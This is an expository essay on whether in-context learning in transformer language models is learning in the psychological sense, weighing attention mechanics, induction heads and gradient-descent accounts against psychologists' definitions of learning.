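# Whether in-context learning in transformers is learning in the psychological sense

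## What in-context learning is

In-context learning is a language model's improvement on a task because of material in its prompt, while the numbers set during its training stay the same. For example, a person types a few worked examples and the model completes the next one correctly, but the improvement disappears once the prompt is gone. Machine-learning researchers have used the name since 2020, mostly without worrying about whether the process is learning. Psychologists have argued for much longer over what counts as learning, and it is far from obvious that a program processing a prompt is learning in the sense they meant.

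Here is a small case, with a rule made up for the purpose:

```
The train left without us -> bar
My sister called with good news -> foo
The heating broke again in January -> bar
The children laughed all afternoon ->
```

The next word should be "foo". Programmers use both words as empty placeholders, so training on ordinary text wouldn't lead a model to associate either one with a happy afternoon. Copying the most common label or the most recent one would wrongly give "bar". The three finished lines are demonstrations, meaning input-output examples placed in the prompt, and a model that reliably completes such prompts correctly must be using information from the demonstrations.

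### From prompt to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. Before a transformer processes a prompt, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers that also carries information about the token's position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which modifies them. GPT-3, the model that made in-context learning famous, has 96 layers and uses vectors of 12,288 numbers.

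Most of the dispute about learning depends on the difference between two kinds of numbers in the network, weights and activations. The weights determine how the network turns input into output. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. They start out random. During pretraining, the network predicts the next token of some text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the true token more likely. This repeats over billions of steps. Activations, such as the vectors above, are temporary values that the network computes using those weights while it processes a particular input.

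Attention is the part of the network that lets the processing of one token draw on others. Each layer contains many attention heads running side by side. At every position a head computes three shorter vectors from the token's current one: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, the head compares that position's query with the keys at every position up to *i*, turns the comparisons into shares that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

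$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the query, key and value vectors, and *d* is the number of dimensions in a key. Dividing by the square root of *d* keeps the scores from growing too large. The better a query matches a position's key, the larger the share of that position's value in the mixture. Later tokens contribute nothing. After attention, a small network processes each position separately, and then the next layer begins.

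After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position (in the example, the last arrow) into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This next-token prediction is a language model's only output. To get a longer answer, software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and what came before it, so software can compute them once and store them in a key-value cache. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that this cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. The cache is also the place to look for whatever the model has gained from the demonstrations. Attention is the only route from one position to another, so anything the demonstrations contribute to the prediction at the last arrow has to get there through keys and values of the kind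 the cache holds.

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave prompts much like the one above to three models of three to four billion weights and traced how they produced the answer. When one of these models processes a label such as "foo", about twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of the preceding sentence (pleasant or unpleasant, say) to the label's position. That position then has a key that encodes the class and a value that encodes the label. At the last arrow, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with those keys and copy the labels whose keys match.

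Gao and Gao found causal evidence for this by running pairs of prompts that differed in one respect and transplanting activations from one run into the other. When the labels were swapped throughout one prompt, transplanting only the values at the label positions in nine upper layers of one model reproduced 86% of the effect on the answer. When one sentence was replaced with a sentence of the opposite class, the keys accounted for most of the effect. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class barely changed the answer.

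Models of this size are shaky on very short prompts. With one demonstration per class Gao and Gao's models gave the right label about 20% of the time, with two 60–80%, and with six 96%. The jump has a mechanical explanation. Attention shares must add up to one, so a head with nothing to copy still has to put its share somewhere, and these heads put it on the first token of the prompt. They shift it to the labels only when heads in the early layers have registered that some label occurs twice. (One repeated label is enough to release the others, so the foo/bar prompt above qualifies.)

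The models failed to apply some rules, such as those about the third letter of a word or about digits, however many demonstrations they were given. They had no usable signal for those features at the point where the match happens, and when Gao and Gao added a suitable signal by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. So in this setting the prompt supplied only a new pairing between an arbitrary word and a distinction the model could already draw. The study tested only sentence sorting in fairly small models, so the result may not extend to everything a large model does with a long prompt.

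### What is left when the conversation ends

While a model processes a prompt, it computes new activations for each token and its cache grows, but its weights do not change. Once the conversation is over and the software clears the cache, the network is the same as it was before the conversation began. Van Duijn and colleagues accordingly describe a language model as a memory-less function that takes a prompt and returns an answer. A chatbot seems to remember what its user told it ten minutes ago because the surrounding program includes the earlier conversation in each new prompt.

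Another way to give a model a set of examples is to train it further on them, which changes its weights. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) treats in-context learning and further training as alternative channels for the same data, with in-context learning storing it in a temporary memory (for a transformer, the key-value cache) and training storing it in the weights. Van Duijn and colleagues write that in-context learning is learning but not training, because the model gets an answer from examples without any change to its weights. That is a reasonable way to talk, but it stipulates that in-context learning is learning and doesn't argue for it.

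### Where the name came from

The term "in-context learning" comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3. They credit work from 2019 that had already tried the practice. They describe two loops. In the outer loop, pretraining adjusts the weights and the model acquires a broad set of skills. In the inner loop, the model uses those skills on a particular text "to rapidly adapt to or recognize the desired task". They use "in-context learning" only for the inner loop.

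"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" measured in-context learning by varying the number of demonstrations in the prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction and no demonstrations, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with the largest number tested. Larger models gained more from extra demonstrations than smaller ones did. But on some tasks, such as judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 did little better than chance even with demonstrations.

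Brown and colleagues chose "adapt to or recognize" as a deliberate hedge. In a footnote they explain that their terms are meant to "remain agnostic" on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from its training, and they put the word "learning" in quotation marks when they plot scores against the number of demonstrations. Their section on limitations describes a spectrum, from cases where the training text already contained examples just like those in the prompt to cases where the model acquires a skill that it did not have. They guessed that tasks with nonsense words lie near the new-skill end and were sure that the ability to translate comes from pretraining. They also remarked that it is unclear what people learn from scratch. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, follows their broad definition of in-context learning but notes that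 practitioners often reserve the term for cases where the model seems to learn a new task.

### Induction heads

The simplest known mechanism by which a transformer uses its context is the induction head. Suppose a story mentions Zelda Quarrington and the word "Zelda" appears again a page later. An attention head in an early layer has copied information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Quarrington" contains information about "Zelda". At the second "Zelda", a head in a later layer forms a query that matches this information, attends to "Quarrington" and raises its probability as the next word. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write the pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B] and define the heads by their behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens. The mechanism therefore works even for pairs that never occurred together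 in training, because the model learned a general copying procedure in training and takes the pair itself from the prompt.

It is now less clear how much of in-context learning induction heads explain. Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form in a short stretch early in training, just when models become much better at using earlier text. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced that ability, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later tested 12 models on tasks given by demonstrations. They also studied function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task as a whole. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads while sparing function-vector heads did about as little harm as disabling heads at random. Disabling function-vector heads did serious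 damage. Some function-vector heads had started out in training as induction heads, so the simpler mechanism may help the more abstract one develop.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Yin and Steinhardt counted correct answers after ten demonstrations. Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. This comparison includes every benefit of having read more, even if the text contains nothing like a task. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, they too found that induction heads mattered more, except in the smallest models.

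### Wider and narrower uses of the term

In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) use the wide sense at its broadest. They count any use of earlier context that improves later predictions as a kind of in-context learning, provided that the model acquired the ability by training on many different sequences. This includes following an instruction, continuing a series of numbers, and working out that "it" means the trophy in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big". Their simplest case is a task in which a network receives one item and must give it back after a delay. They point out that even this can involve something new, since a network trained on the task can store and return items that were not in its training data.

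They concede that so broad a definition "may seem to render the term vacuous". They reply that if a model meets a truly novel definition in its prompt and then uses it to answer questions correctly, most readers will agree that the model has learned something. It seems to them a small step from there to saying the same of a model that links a pronoun to a new character. The first claim is persuasive, but the step is larger than they allow. A person who sees what "it" refers to has understood a sentence, but few would say that the person had learned anything, except in the thin sense of now knowing what was too big. The broad definition does capture a continuity of mechanism, since a circuit that developed for repeated names may later serve for repeated tasks.

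The philosophers Millière and Buckner choose their words more carefully. They write that a deployed model does not learn in the usual machine-learning sense, because its weights are frozen. Its ability to adjust to the prompt, including to tasks outside its explicit training, "can be seen as" a form of on-the-fly "learning" or adaptation (the quotation marks around "learning" are theirs), and more generally as pattern completion. They warn against what they call the Redescription Fallacy, which is to argue that a system can't have some mental capacity because its workings can be described more plainly. A piano can be described as a set of hammers striking strings, but it still produces harmony. Describing in-context learning as pattern completion therefore doesn't rule out that it is learning, unless someone shows that completing patterns the way these models do falls short of learning.

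A rat that has heard a tone before each of several shocks will freeze at the tone the next morning. A child who hears the name of an unfamiliar animal may use it a week later. Each lacked something, got it from experience and kept it, and it is clear that the rat or the child is what learned. For the word "learning" to apply in the same way to the foo/bar prompt, three things would have to be true, and all of them are in doubt. The model would have to have acquired the rule from the demonstrations, but it may only have picked out a rule it could already follow. The change would have to be of the right kind, although it is stored in a cache and disappears with it. And something, either the network or the running system around it, would have to have lacked the rule before and have it afterward. These conditions may be too strict, since a rat that has forgotten the tone by evening presumably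 still learned something at noon. How long a change must last, and whether it must be a change in the animal or only in its behavior, depends on the definition of learning.

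## What psychologists count as learning

Psychologists have never agreed on a definition of learning. Barron, Hebets and colleagues, in *Embracing multiple definitions of learning* (2015), collected about fifty definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioral ecology and machine learning, and noted that many textbooks don't offer one. Most definitions develop one of three ideas. The enduring-change definition treats learning as a lasting change that comes from experience. The functional definition treats it as a change in behavior that comes from regularities in the environment, whatever the mechanism. The structural definition treats it as a change inside a system that results from information the system has processed. Whether a model learns anything from the foo/bar prompt depends largely on which definition one uses.

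### Change that lasts

Gregory Kimble proposed an influential version of the enduring-change definition in 1961. He defined learning as "a relatively permanent change in a behavioral tendency" that results from reinforced practice, meaning practice that leads to reward or punishment. He explained this definition in the introduction to *Learning*, an encyclopedia article he wrote with Brogden and colleagues.

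Kimble chose most of these words to exclude other kinds of change. The reference to practice excludes maturation. People speak of a child "learning to walk", but Kimble reports that walking comes almost entirely from growing up. Permanence excludes shifts in motivation, such as a rat running faster because it is hungry. Reinforcement excludes forgetting and extinction, the fading of a response once the rewards stop. The word "tendency" allows for learning that never shows in behavior. For example, a boy scout may learn that moss usually grows on the north side of trees but never get lost in a forest and need to use it. Kimble also counts bad habits as learning, because his definition doesn't require improvement.

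Michael Domjan's widely used textbook defines learning as "an enduring change in the mechanisms of behavior" that results from experience with particular stimuli and responses. Domjan refers to mechanisms rather than behavior itself because, as Barron and colleagues report, behavior changes for too many other reasons. Someone who sprains an ankle walks more slowly afterward but hasn't learned to walk slowly. Applying this definition requires finding the mechanism, which is hard in a rat and much easier in a transformer, where researchers can read every weight and activation, though reading them doesn't by itself explain what they do.

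An experiment that Tolman and Honzik published in 1930 gave psychologists a further reason to look beyond behavior. They put three groups of rats through a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and the third found none until day 11. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the rats that never got food. Once the food appeared, their errors dropped almost at once to about the level of the rats that had always found it. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, conclude that these rats had been learning the maze while they seemed to wander aimlessly. Psychologists call this latent learning. It is a problem for Kimble's definition because, although "tendency" allows for hidden changes, "reinforced practice" excludes those acquired without a reward.

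### Performance and retention

Soderstrom and Bjork use the maze experiment to introduce the distinction between performance and learning. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or just after it. Learning is the relatively permanent change that supports retention (still being able to do something after a period of disuse) and transfer (being able to do it in other situations where it is useful). Their review covers decades of evidence that performance is a poor guide to learning.

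Fatigue, for example, can hide learning. In 1969 Stelmach had people practice climbing a ladder, some with more rest than practice and some with more practice than rest. The group with less rest climbed fewer rungs during training but had caught up by a later test. Performance can also overstate learning. Practicing the same thing repeatedly in one sitting usually raises scores during the session, while spreading the practice out usually improves retention more. Ghodsian, Bjork and Benjamin (1997) warn trainers that performance can be "propped up" by short-term factors peculiar to the training conditions.

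Demonstrations in a prompt look very much like such a prop. OpenAI measured how much demonstrations helped GPT-3 while they were still in the context, so by the standards of this research it measured performance during training. The obvious retention test is to clear the context and ask again, and the model will do no better than it did before it saw the demonstrations.

This test is harsher than the one people face, however. A student whose word list is taken away keeps whatever memory has formed, but clearing a model's context removes both the study material and everything the model computed from it. A closer parallel would be to leave the context in place, add a few thousand words about something else, and then ask the model to label a new sentence. A transformer could pass that test, since attention gives it access to the earlier text. A skeptic will reply that the model can still consult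 the demonstrations, like a student who brings notes to an exam. Whether the stored context is more like notes or memory depends on whether it counts as input to the system or as part of its internal state.

### Defining learning by its cause

De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors, in *What is learning?* (2013), argue for dropping the mechanism from the definition of learning. They define learning as changes in an organism's behavior that result from regularities in its environment. They compare this to evolution, with an individual adapting to its environment within a lifetime as a species does over generations. Under their definition, the change doesn't have to be an improvement or to last.

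Their innovation is the word "regularities". An older definition, common in textbooks, called learning a change in behavior due to experience. Critics objected that this would count jumping at a loud bang as learning. De Houwer and colleagues exclude that case because a single stimulus at a single moment isn't a regularity. The same stimulus on several occasions is a regularity, and so is the joint occurrence of two stimuli, even if it happens only once. A change in an animal's behavior caused by one pairing of a light and a shock therefore still counts as learning.

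The definition also covers Tolman and Honzik's rats. Their early days in the maze caused their good performance after day 11. A cause in this sense doesn't have to be present when its effect occurs, so the explanation doesn't need to mention what was in the rats' heads in the meantime. The drawback is that an observer can say that learning has taken place only once behavior has changed at least once, and so can't yet say whether the scout who never gets lost has learned anything.

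To check whether a change is learning, an experimenter varies the regularity, holds everything else constant and sees whether behavior changes with it. De Houwer and colleagues give the example of newborn babies, who close their hands when something touches the palm but later stop doing so. The loss of this reflex is learning if repeated touching caused it, but not if a genetically programmed change in the brain did. In principle, an experimenter could find out by varying how often the baby's palm is touched, but this would require an unacceptable degree of control over the baby's life. The experiment is easy with a language model. Gao and Gao swapped labels, changing only how they were paired with sentences, and the model's answer changed accordingly.

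One of their arguments for leaving out the mechanism is historical. Until the early 1970s, many researchers equated classical conditioning with one process, the unconscious linking of a stimulus to a response. Experiments then found very little evidence of that process in people. In 1974 the psychologist William Brewer concluded that there was no convincing evidence of conditioning in adult humans, and many of his colleagues lost interest in the subject. But people's responses did change after pairings of stimuli, even though the proposed explanation had failed. Similarly, if researchers define in-context learning as a particular computation inside the network, and the network turns out to do something else, they could wrongly conclude that the model has learned nothing from its demonstrations.

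De Houwer and colleagues also count learning from instructions, which is the case closest to a prompt. A person told that a shock will follow a light may react to the light with fear without ever having felt the shock. The pairing of the words "light" and "shock" can't be the whole explanation, because "a light will not be followed by a shock" pairs the same words. They call this moderated learning, because the pairing has its effect only thanks to the many earlier experiences that gave the person language. With pretraining in place of those experiences, this fairly describes what happens with the foo/bar prompt. A person's ability to learn from a sentence depends just as heavily on earlier experience, so the model's dependence on pretraining doesn't stop in-context learning from counting as learning.

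The 2013 definition is worded to cover only organisms, which excludes language models. De Houwer and Hughes (2023), in *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups*, replaced "organism" with "system". *Machine Psychology* (Johansson, 2024) explains that in this wider version, behavior is a change from one state to another in relation to a stimulus, and a system is a set of states that an observer picks out to describe such changes. A robot, a gene or a school of fish can therefore be a learner. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, De Houwer calls the definition "mechanism-free" and says that even evolution could count, with the species as the system that learns. De Houwer and Hughes still distinguish learning from damaging or programming a system. If an engineer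 writes a rule that labels pleasant sentences "foo", the program's behavior changes, but the program hasn't learned.

### Defining learning by what changes inside

Barron and colleagues think most of the definitions they collected fit under one broad concept, "a structured updating of system properties based on processing of new information". This structural definition doesn't require mental states or neurons, and they say explicitly that machines and reflex arcs can learn. Under this definition, a change in behavior is evidence of learning but is not the learning itself. They think each field can keep the definition that suits its experiments, as long as researchers make clear which one they are using.

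Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, are less relaxed about having so many definitions and propose a single one that combines structure and function. In their version, a system processes information from its environment, and its properties change in a way that alters both what it could do and how it reacts to that information. They give a reason for each part:

- A system can learn something without showing it, which they call the problem of "behavioral silence", so the definition refers to what the system could do and not only to what it does.
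- Maturation and the direct effects of hormones also involve some processing of information, so the information has to come from the environment.
- They avoid the word "experience" because it suggests awareness, and few people would accept that computers experience anything.
- Someone who has learned that Paris is the capital of France reacts differently on hearing it again, so the reaction to the same information has to change.

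The last requirement suggests a test that a transformer can pass, at least within one context. If the line "The train left without us -> bar" appears a second time, induction heads will make "bar" a more probable continuation than it was the first time. Lövdén and colleagues leave the kind of internal change open, so their definition doesn't seem to exclude a model with frozen weights. They give the updating of connection strengths as an example of a learning process, but warn that a definition in terms of connection weights would be too narrow for use across disciplines.

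They object that the functional definition mistakes learned behavior, the product of learning, for the process. De Houwer would accept that it describes learned behavior, since he says in his interview that he defines learning "as learned behavior". The disagreement is therefore largely about whether to call the process or the product "learning". The choice matters in a case where a model processes the three demonstrations and the software clears the context before anyone asks a question. The model may have learned something and lost it on the structural definition, but on the functional definition no learning occurred because its behavior did not change.

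### How long a change must last

Only about a dozen of the definitions that Barron and colleagues collected say that the change must last. The collection includes two definitions from the textbook writers Kolb and Whishaw, one with "relatively permanent" and one without it. Papaj and Prokopy, who studied learning in insects, defined learning in 1986 as a *reversible* change in behavior with experience. Three years later they listed as one of its marks that the change wanes when the experience stops. None of the definitions listed under machine learning mentions permanence. Under the best known, Tom Mitchell's from 1997, a program learns if its performance on some class of tasks improves with experience. GPT-3 meets that description on general-knowledge questions if reading a prompt counts as experience, which may be why engineers objected so little to the name "in-context learning."

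Psychologists who do require permanence rarely say how long a change must last. Pan and Bjork (2020) refer to keeping knowledge across weeks, months and years, a sensible standard for schooling. Staddon, writing about animals, asks only for a change that is specific and "only partly reversible". His textbook chapter *Operant Behavior* compares a cat with *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond animal. When irritating red particles drift into a *Stentor*, it first bends away, then reverses the current that carries its food, and finally contracts into its tube. If the particles are still there when it comes out, it skips the earlier steps and contracts at once. Staddon grants that this is an essential feature of learning, a change in potential behavior as a result of experience. But after 24 hours the *Stentor* will almost certainly start again from the beginning, whereas a cat that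 has worked out how to escape from a box will still do better after a week than on its first attempt.

These two animals happen to differ at a day and a week, but Staddon doesn't treat either as a threshold. He thinks the name "long-term memory" wrongly emphasizes duration. The cat's kind of memory is distinctive because the right situation can bring back the old behavior. *Stentor*'s change mostly decays with time, and a new experience in the meantime is likely to erase it.

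By this standard, a language model resembles the cat within a single context, because a familiar cue can bring back the matching response after pages of unrelated text. Once the context is gone, the model does worse than *Stentor*, because its behavior returns to normal immediately rather than gradually. No cue can then bring back the pairing of "foo" with happy afternoons unless someone supplies the demonstrations again.

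### The definitions applied to the prompt

The table applies each definition to a model that reads the three foo/bar demonstrations and reliably gives the right label for the fourth sentence.

| Definition | Requirement | Does the prompt case meet it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduring change (Kimble) | A relatively permanent change in a behavioral tendency, from reinforced practice | No | The change ends with the context, and the model gets no reward |
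| Enduring change (Domjan) | An enduring change in the mechanisms of behavior, from experience | No, on the usual reading | Whether the key-value cache is part of the mechanism, and whether the life of a context is long enough |
| Retention and transfer (Soderstrom and Bjork) | A relatively permanent change that supports later use, including in new situations | No, if the test clears the context | Whether a fair test of retention may leave the context in place |
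| Functional, for organisms (De Houwer and colleagues) | A change in an organism's behavior that results from regularities in its environment | No | Only the word "organism" |
| Functional, for systems (De Houwer and Hughes) | A change in how a system responds to a stimulus, resulting from regularities in its environment | Yes | Whether the demonstrations belong to the environment or are part of the stimulus |
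| Structural (Barron and colleagues) | A structured updating of system properties from new information | Probably | Whether stored activations are properties of the system |
| Combined (Lövdén and colleagues) | A change of system properties that alters potential behavior and reactions to the information | Probably | The same, and whether a changed reaction within one context is enough |

So the model does not meet the definitions that require permanence. It meets, or probably meets, the others, except the version restricted to organisms. Its frozen weights would rule out learning only if changes elsewhere in the system could not count, and none of these definitions includes that restriction.

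### Is the functional definition too generous?

A ten-line program can read a text and print its most common word. It prints "rain" for a weather report from Bergen and "butter" for a cookbook. Its output depends on a regularity in the text, which an experimenter could confirm by editing the text. If this counts as learning, the functional definition is very easy to satisfy, and it would be unremarkable for a language model to satisfy it.

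Supporters of the definition could accept the result. De Houwer and Hughes want a concept broad enough to cover genes and schools of fish. The interesting differences between learners can then lie in which kinds of regularity affect them and under what conditions. For example, the word counter responds only to how often a word occurs, while a language model responds to the relation between a sentence's meaning and an arbitrary label.

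They could also deny that the word counter learns, because it always responds to a given text in the same way and so never comes to treat a stimulus differently. But the same argument could count against the model. If the demonstrations and the last line together make up one stimulus, the model also gives the same probabilities for the same stimulus every time, and there is no change in behavior to explain. De Houwer and colleagues' wording partly answers this objection, because it allows the regularity to be in the organism's present environment as well as its past one. A person who reads three worked examples on a page and then solves a fourth problem is in much the same position as the model, and few would say that the whole page was a single stimulus.

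Some researchers with broadly the same outlook do require the system to retain some change. *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior*, which proposes studying machines with the methods of behavior analysis, restricts the field to devices that rely on "retained system changes". A key-value cache could count as a retained change while the conversation continues, but the word counter's tally would count only for the second or so that it exists.

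### Is the enduring-change definition too narrow?

An understudy called in at short notice may learn forty lines in the afternoon, deliver them that evening and be unable to recall them by the weekend. It would be strange to say that the understudy never learned the part. Soderstrom and Bjork can answer that this was performance, and they insist on the word for a practical reason. People tend to judge their learning by how well practice is going, so they often prefer methods that help them retain less. The distinction is useful to students and teachers because it shows that short-lived gains are poor evidence of lasting ones, but it leaves open whether a short-lived gain can be a short-lived kind of learning.

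Psychologists also included permanence in the definition partly to exclude changes that aren't learning. Kimble used it to exclude changes in motivation, and it also excludes tiredness and the jump at a loud bang. Other clauses of the definition now exclude such cases. Tiredness and the jump don't depend on a regularity in the relevant way, and a sprained ankle isn't a response to information. If excluding such cases were the only reason to require permanence, psychologists could drop the requirement without losing anything.

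Lövdén and colleagues point out that in everyday usage learning means both absorbing information and retaining it, and they want a scientific definition to stay close to that usage. Their definition doesn't specify how long the information has to be retained. That may be right, because it is hard to say what the requirement would be. A student who understands a proof at noon and dies at one o'clock did learn it, so what matters must be something like how long the change would have lasted if nothing had interfered, rather than how long it did last. Stored keys and values don't fade by themselves. Software deletes them, but it could keep them for years.

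A defender of permanence can still reasonably answer that the student would have carried the proof into the next conversation, while the model carries nothing into its next one. This seems to be the most important difference between the foo/bar prompt and ordinary human learning. It justifies saying that the model has not learned in the sense that matters to a teacher but, as with the understudy's forgetting, it doesn't justify saying that nothing was learned while the context lasted.

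It is harder to say how much was learned, and the more permissive definitions help little with that. Suppose a shopkeeper in Brussels speaks French and Dutch. Three customers in a row greet her in French, and she greets the fourth in French before he speaks. A regularity has changed her behavior, and she has taken in new information, so she has learned something on the functional and structural definitions. But she already knew French, and learned only which language her customers were using that morning. The three demonstrations may likewise have only indicated which rule to use, among those the model already had, or they may have given it a new one. To find out which, one has to look at what the network computes from the demonstrations.

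## The view that the model runs gradient descent on its prompt

One proposal is that the network computes from the demonstrations roughly what a training algorithm would compute from them. On this view, gradient descent, the procedure that sets the weights during pretraining, also runs on a small scale inside the forward pass, in which the layers process a prompt once to produce a prediction. If so, the case for calling the process learning looks strong, since machine learning researchers accept gradient descent as a learning algorithm.

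Gradient descent improves a model through small corrections that reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are on some examples. It calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The step size, or learning rate, determines how far the weights move.

The smallest possible case is a model with a single weight *w* that predicts *y* from *x* by multiplying *x* by *w*. Take two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit the rule "double it". With half the mean squared error as the loss, the loss and its slope are

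$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \frac{dL}{dw}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

If *w* starts at 0, the model predicts 0 for both examples, with errors of −2 and −4. The slope of the loss is (−2×1 − 4×2)/2 = −5. A step of size 0.2 against the slope raises *w* from 0 to 1 and reduces the loss from 5 to 1.25. For the input 3, the model now predicts 3, which is halfway from its initial prediction of 0 to the correct answer of 6.

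### One gradient step in one attention layer

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attention layer can produce the same 3 while its own weights stay fixed. The paper uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the step that turns comparisons into shares. A head then just multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query, and adds up the results. In the paper's setup, each token contains an input and its label.

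The derivation takes one line. After a single gradient step from a starting weight *w*₀, with step size *η*, the prediction for a new input *x* is

$$(w_0+\Delta w)\,x \;=\; w_0x+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\underbrace{(y_i-w_0x_i)}_{\text{value}}\;\underbrace{x_i}_{\text{key}}\;\underbrace{x}_{\text{query}}$$

The sum on the right is linear attention. Each example's input is its key, the new input is the query, and the value is the error the starting weight makes on the example. When *w*₀ is 0, the error is the label. A layer therefore performs the step if its weights pick out the input part of each token for keys and queries and the label part for values, and scale the result by *η*/*N*. The same argument works when inputs and labels are vectors and *w* is a matrix.

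In the example, the keys are 1 and 2, the values are 2 and 4, and the query is 3. The matches are 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6. Multiplying them by the values gives 6 and 24, which add up to 30. The scale is 0.2/2 = 0.1, so the layer outputs 3.

The two calculations differ only in where the brackets go. Gradient descent computes (2×1 + 4×2)×3, where the number in brackets, once scaled, is the new weight. Attention computes 2×(1×3) + 4×(2×3) without ever producing the new weight.

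Stacking such layers gives further steps of gradient descent. While computing its prediction, the first layer also subtracts the part of each example's label that the new weight already explains, so the labels 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. A second layer uses these remainders to raise the prediction to 4.5, and a third raises it to 5.25.

### Do trained networks find this solution?

The derivation shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems, each with a new randomly drawn rule and ten examples. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the ones they had constructed by hand. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer's errors also grew just as a tuned gradient step's did. Matching errors are better evidence of a shared procedure than matching correct answers,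 because many methods can get the right answer. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that one gradient step is the best a layer of this kind can do on such data.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, and their behavior fitted a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. In another experiment, inputs and labels were separate tokens, as they would be in a language model's prompt. The first of two layers then appeared to copy each label to its input's position, much as the first head in an induction circuit copies the previous word, and the second layer took the gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues call such networks mesa-optimizers, a term from AI safety for a trained model that runs its own optimization procedure.

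A single layer of ordinary attention, which uses the softmax, could not match gradient descent, though two heads together could approximate it by subtracting one output from the other. In the worked example, with the same keys, values and query, the softmax gives the two examples weights of about 5% and 95%. The output is then a weighted average of their labels, 2 and 4, which is about 3.9, and no query could push it above 4.

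Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier with a more complicated construction, which needs several layers for a single step of gradient descent and takes the examples one at a time. They also compared trained transformers with textbook methods, including ridge regression, which finds the best-fitting weights in one calculation while keeping them small. Gradient descent described only their smaller models well, and the larger ones came closer to the best possible predictor. So even for these networks, there is better evidence that they carry out some learning algorithm than that the algorithm is gradient descent.

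### The evidence from language models

The networks in those experiments were trained only on regression problems laid out as examples. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) went further and proposed that a GPT model trained on ordinary text in effect fine-tunes itself on its demonstrations. Without the softmax, attention to the demonstrations adds a term to a head's output that has the same form as the effect of a change in the head's weights. They then compared in-context learning with real fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, using two models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification tasks.

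In-context learning corrected more than 85% of the answers that fine-tuning corrected. The two methods also shifted the models' activations in somewhat similar directions. The average similarities were 0.19 and 0.23, where 1 would mean the same direction and random shifts scored about 0.

Both results are weaker than they look. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model's overlap with fine-tuning was 92%, but in-context learning gave the right answer to 93% of *all* the reviews, so it would have overlapped that much with almost any method. On some other tasks, the overlap was larger than accuracy alone would explain. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) describes a flaw in the similarity scores. Dai and colleagues normalized the activations before comparing them, which lets even two unrelated random shifts score 0.25 if they are large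 enough.

Deutch and colleagues corrected the measure and added untrained networks as a control. These networks can't learn in context, yet on four of five tasks they resembled fine-tuning at least as much as the trained model did. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention, the trained model resembled fine-tuning more closely on three of the five tasks. Fine-tuning also corrects early layers using error signals from later ones, which can't happen in a forward pass because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Deutch and colleagues devised a form of gradient descent that respects this limit. It resembled in-context learning more closely, raising the average similarity on the corrected measure from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

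Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some set of weights lets a transformer simulate gradient descent from the claim that the weights produced by pretraining on text do so. The constructions establish the first claim and give little support to the second. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would need key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and the real matrices are nowhere near that sparse. The layer would also have to adjust its scale to the number of demonstrations, and the construction doesn't specify how.

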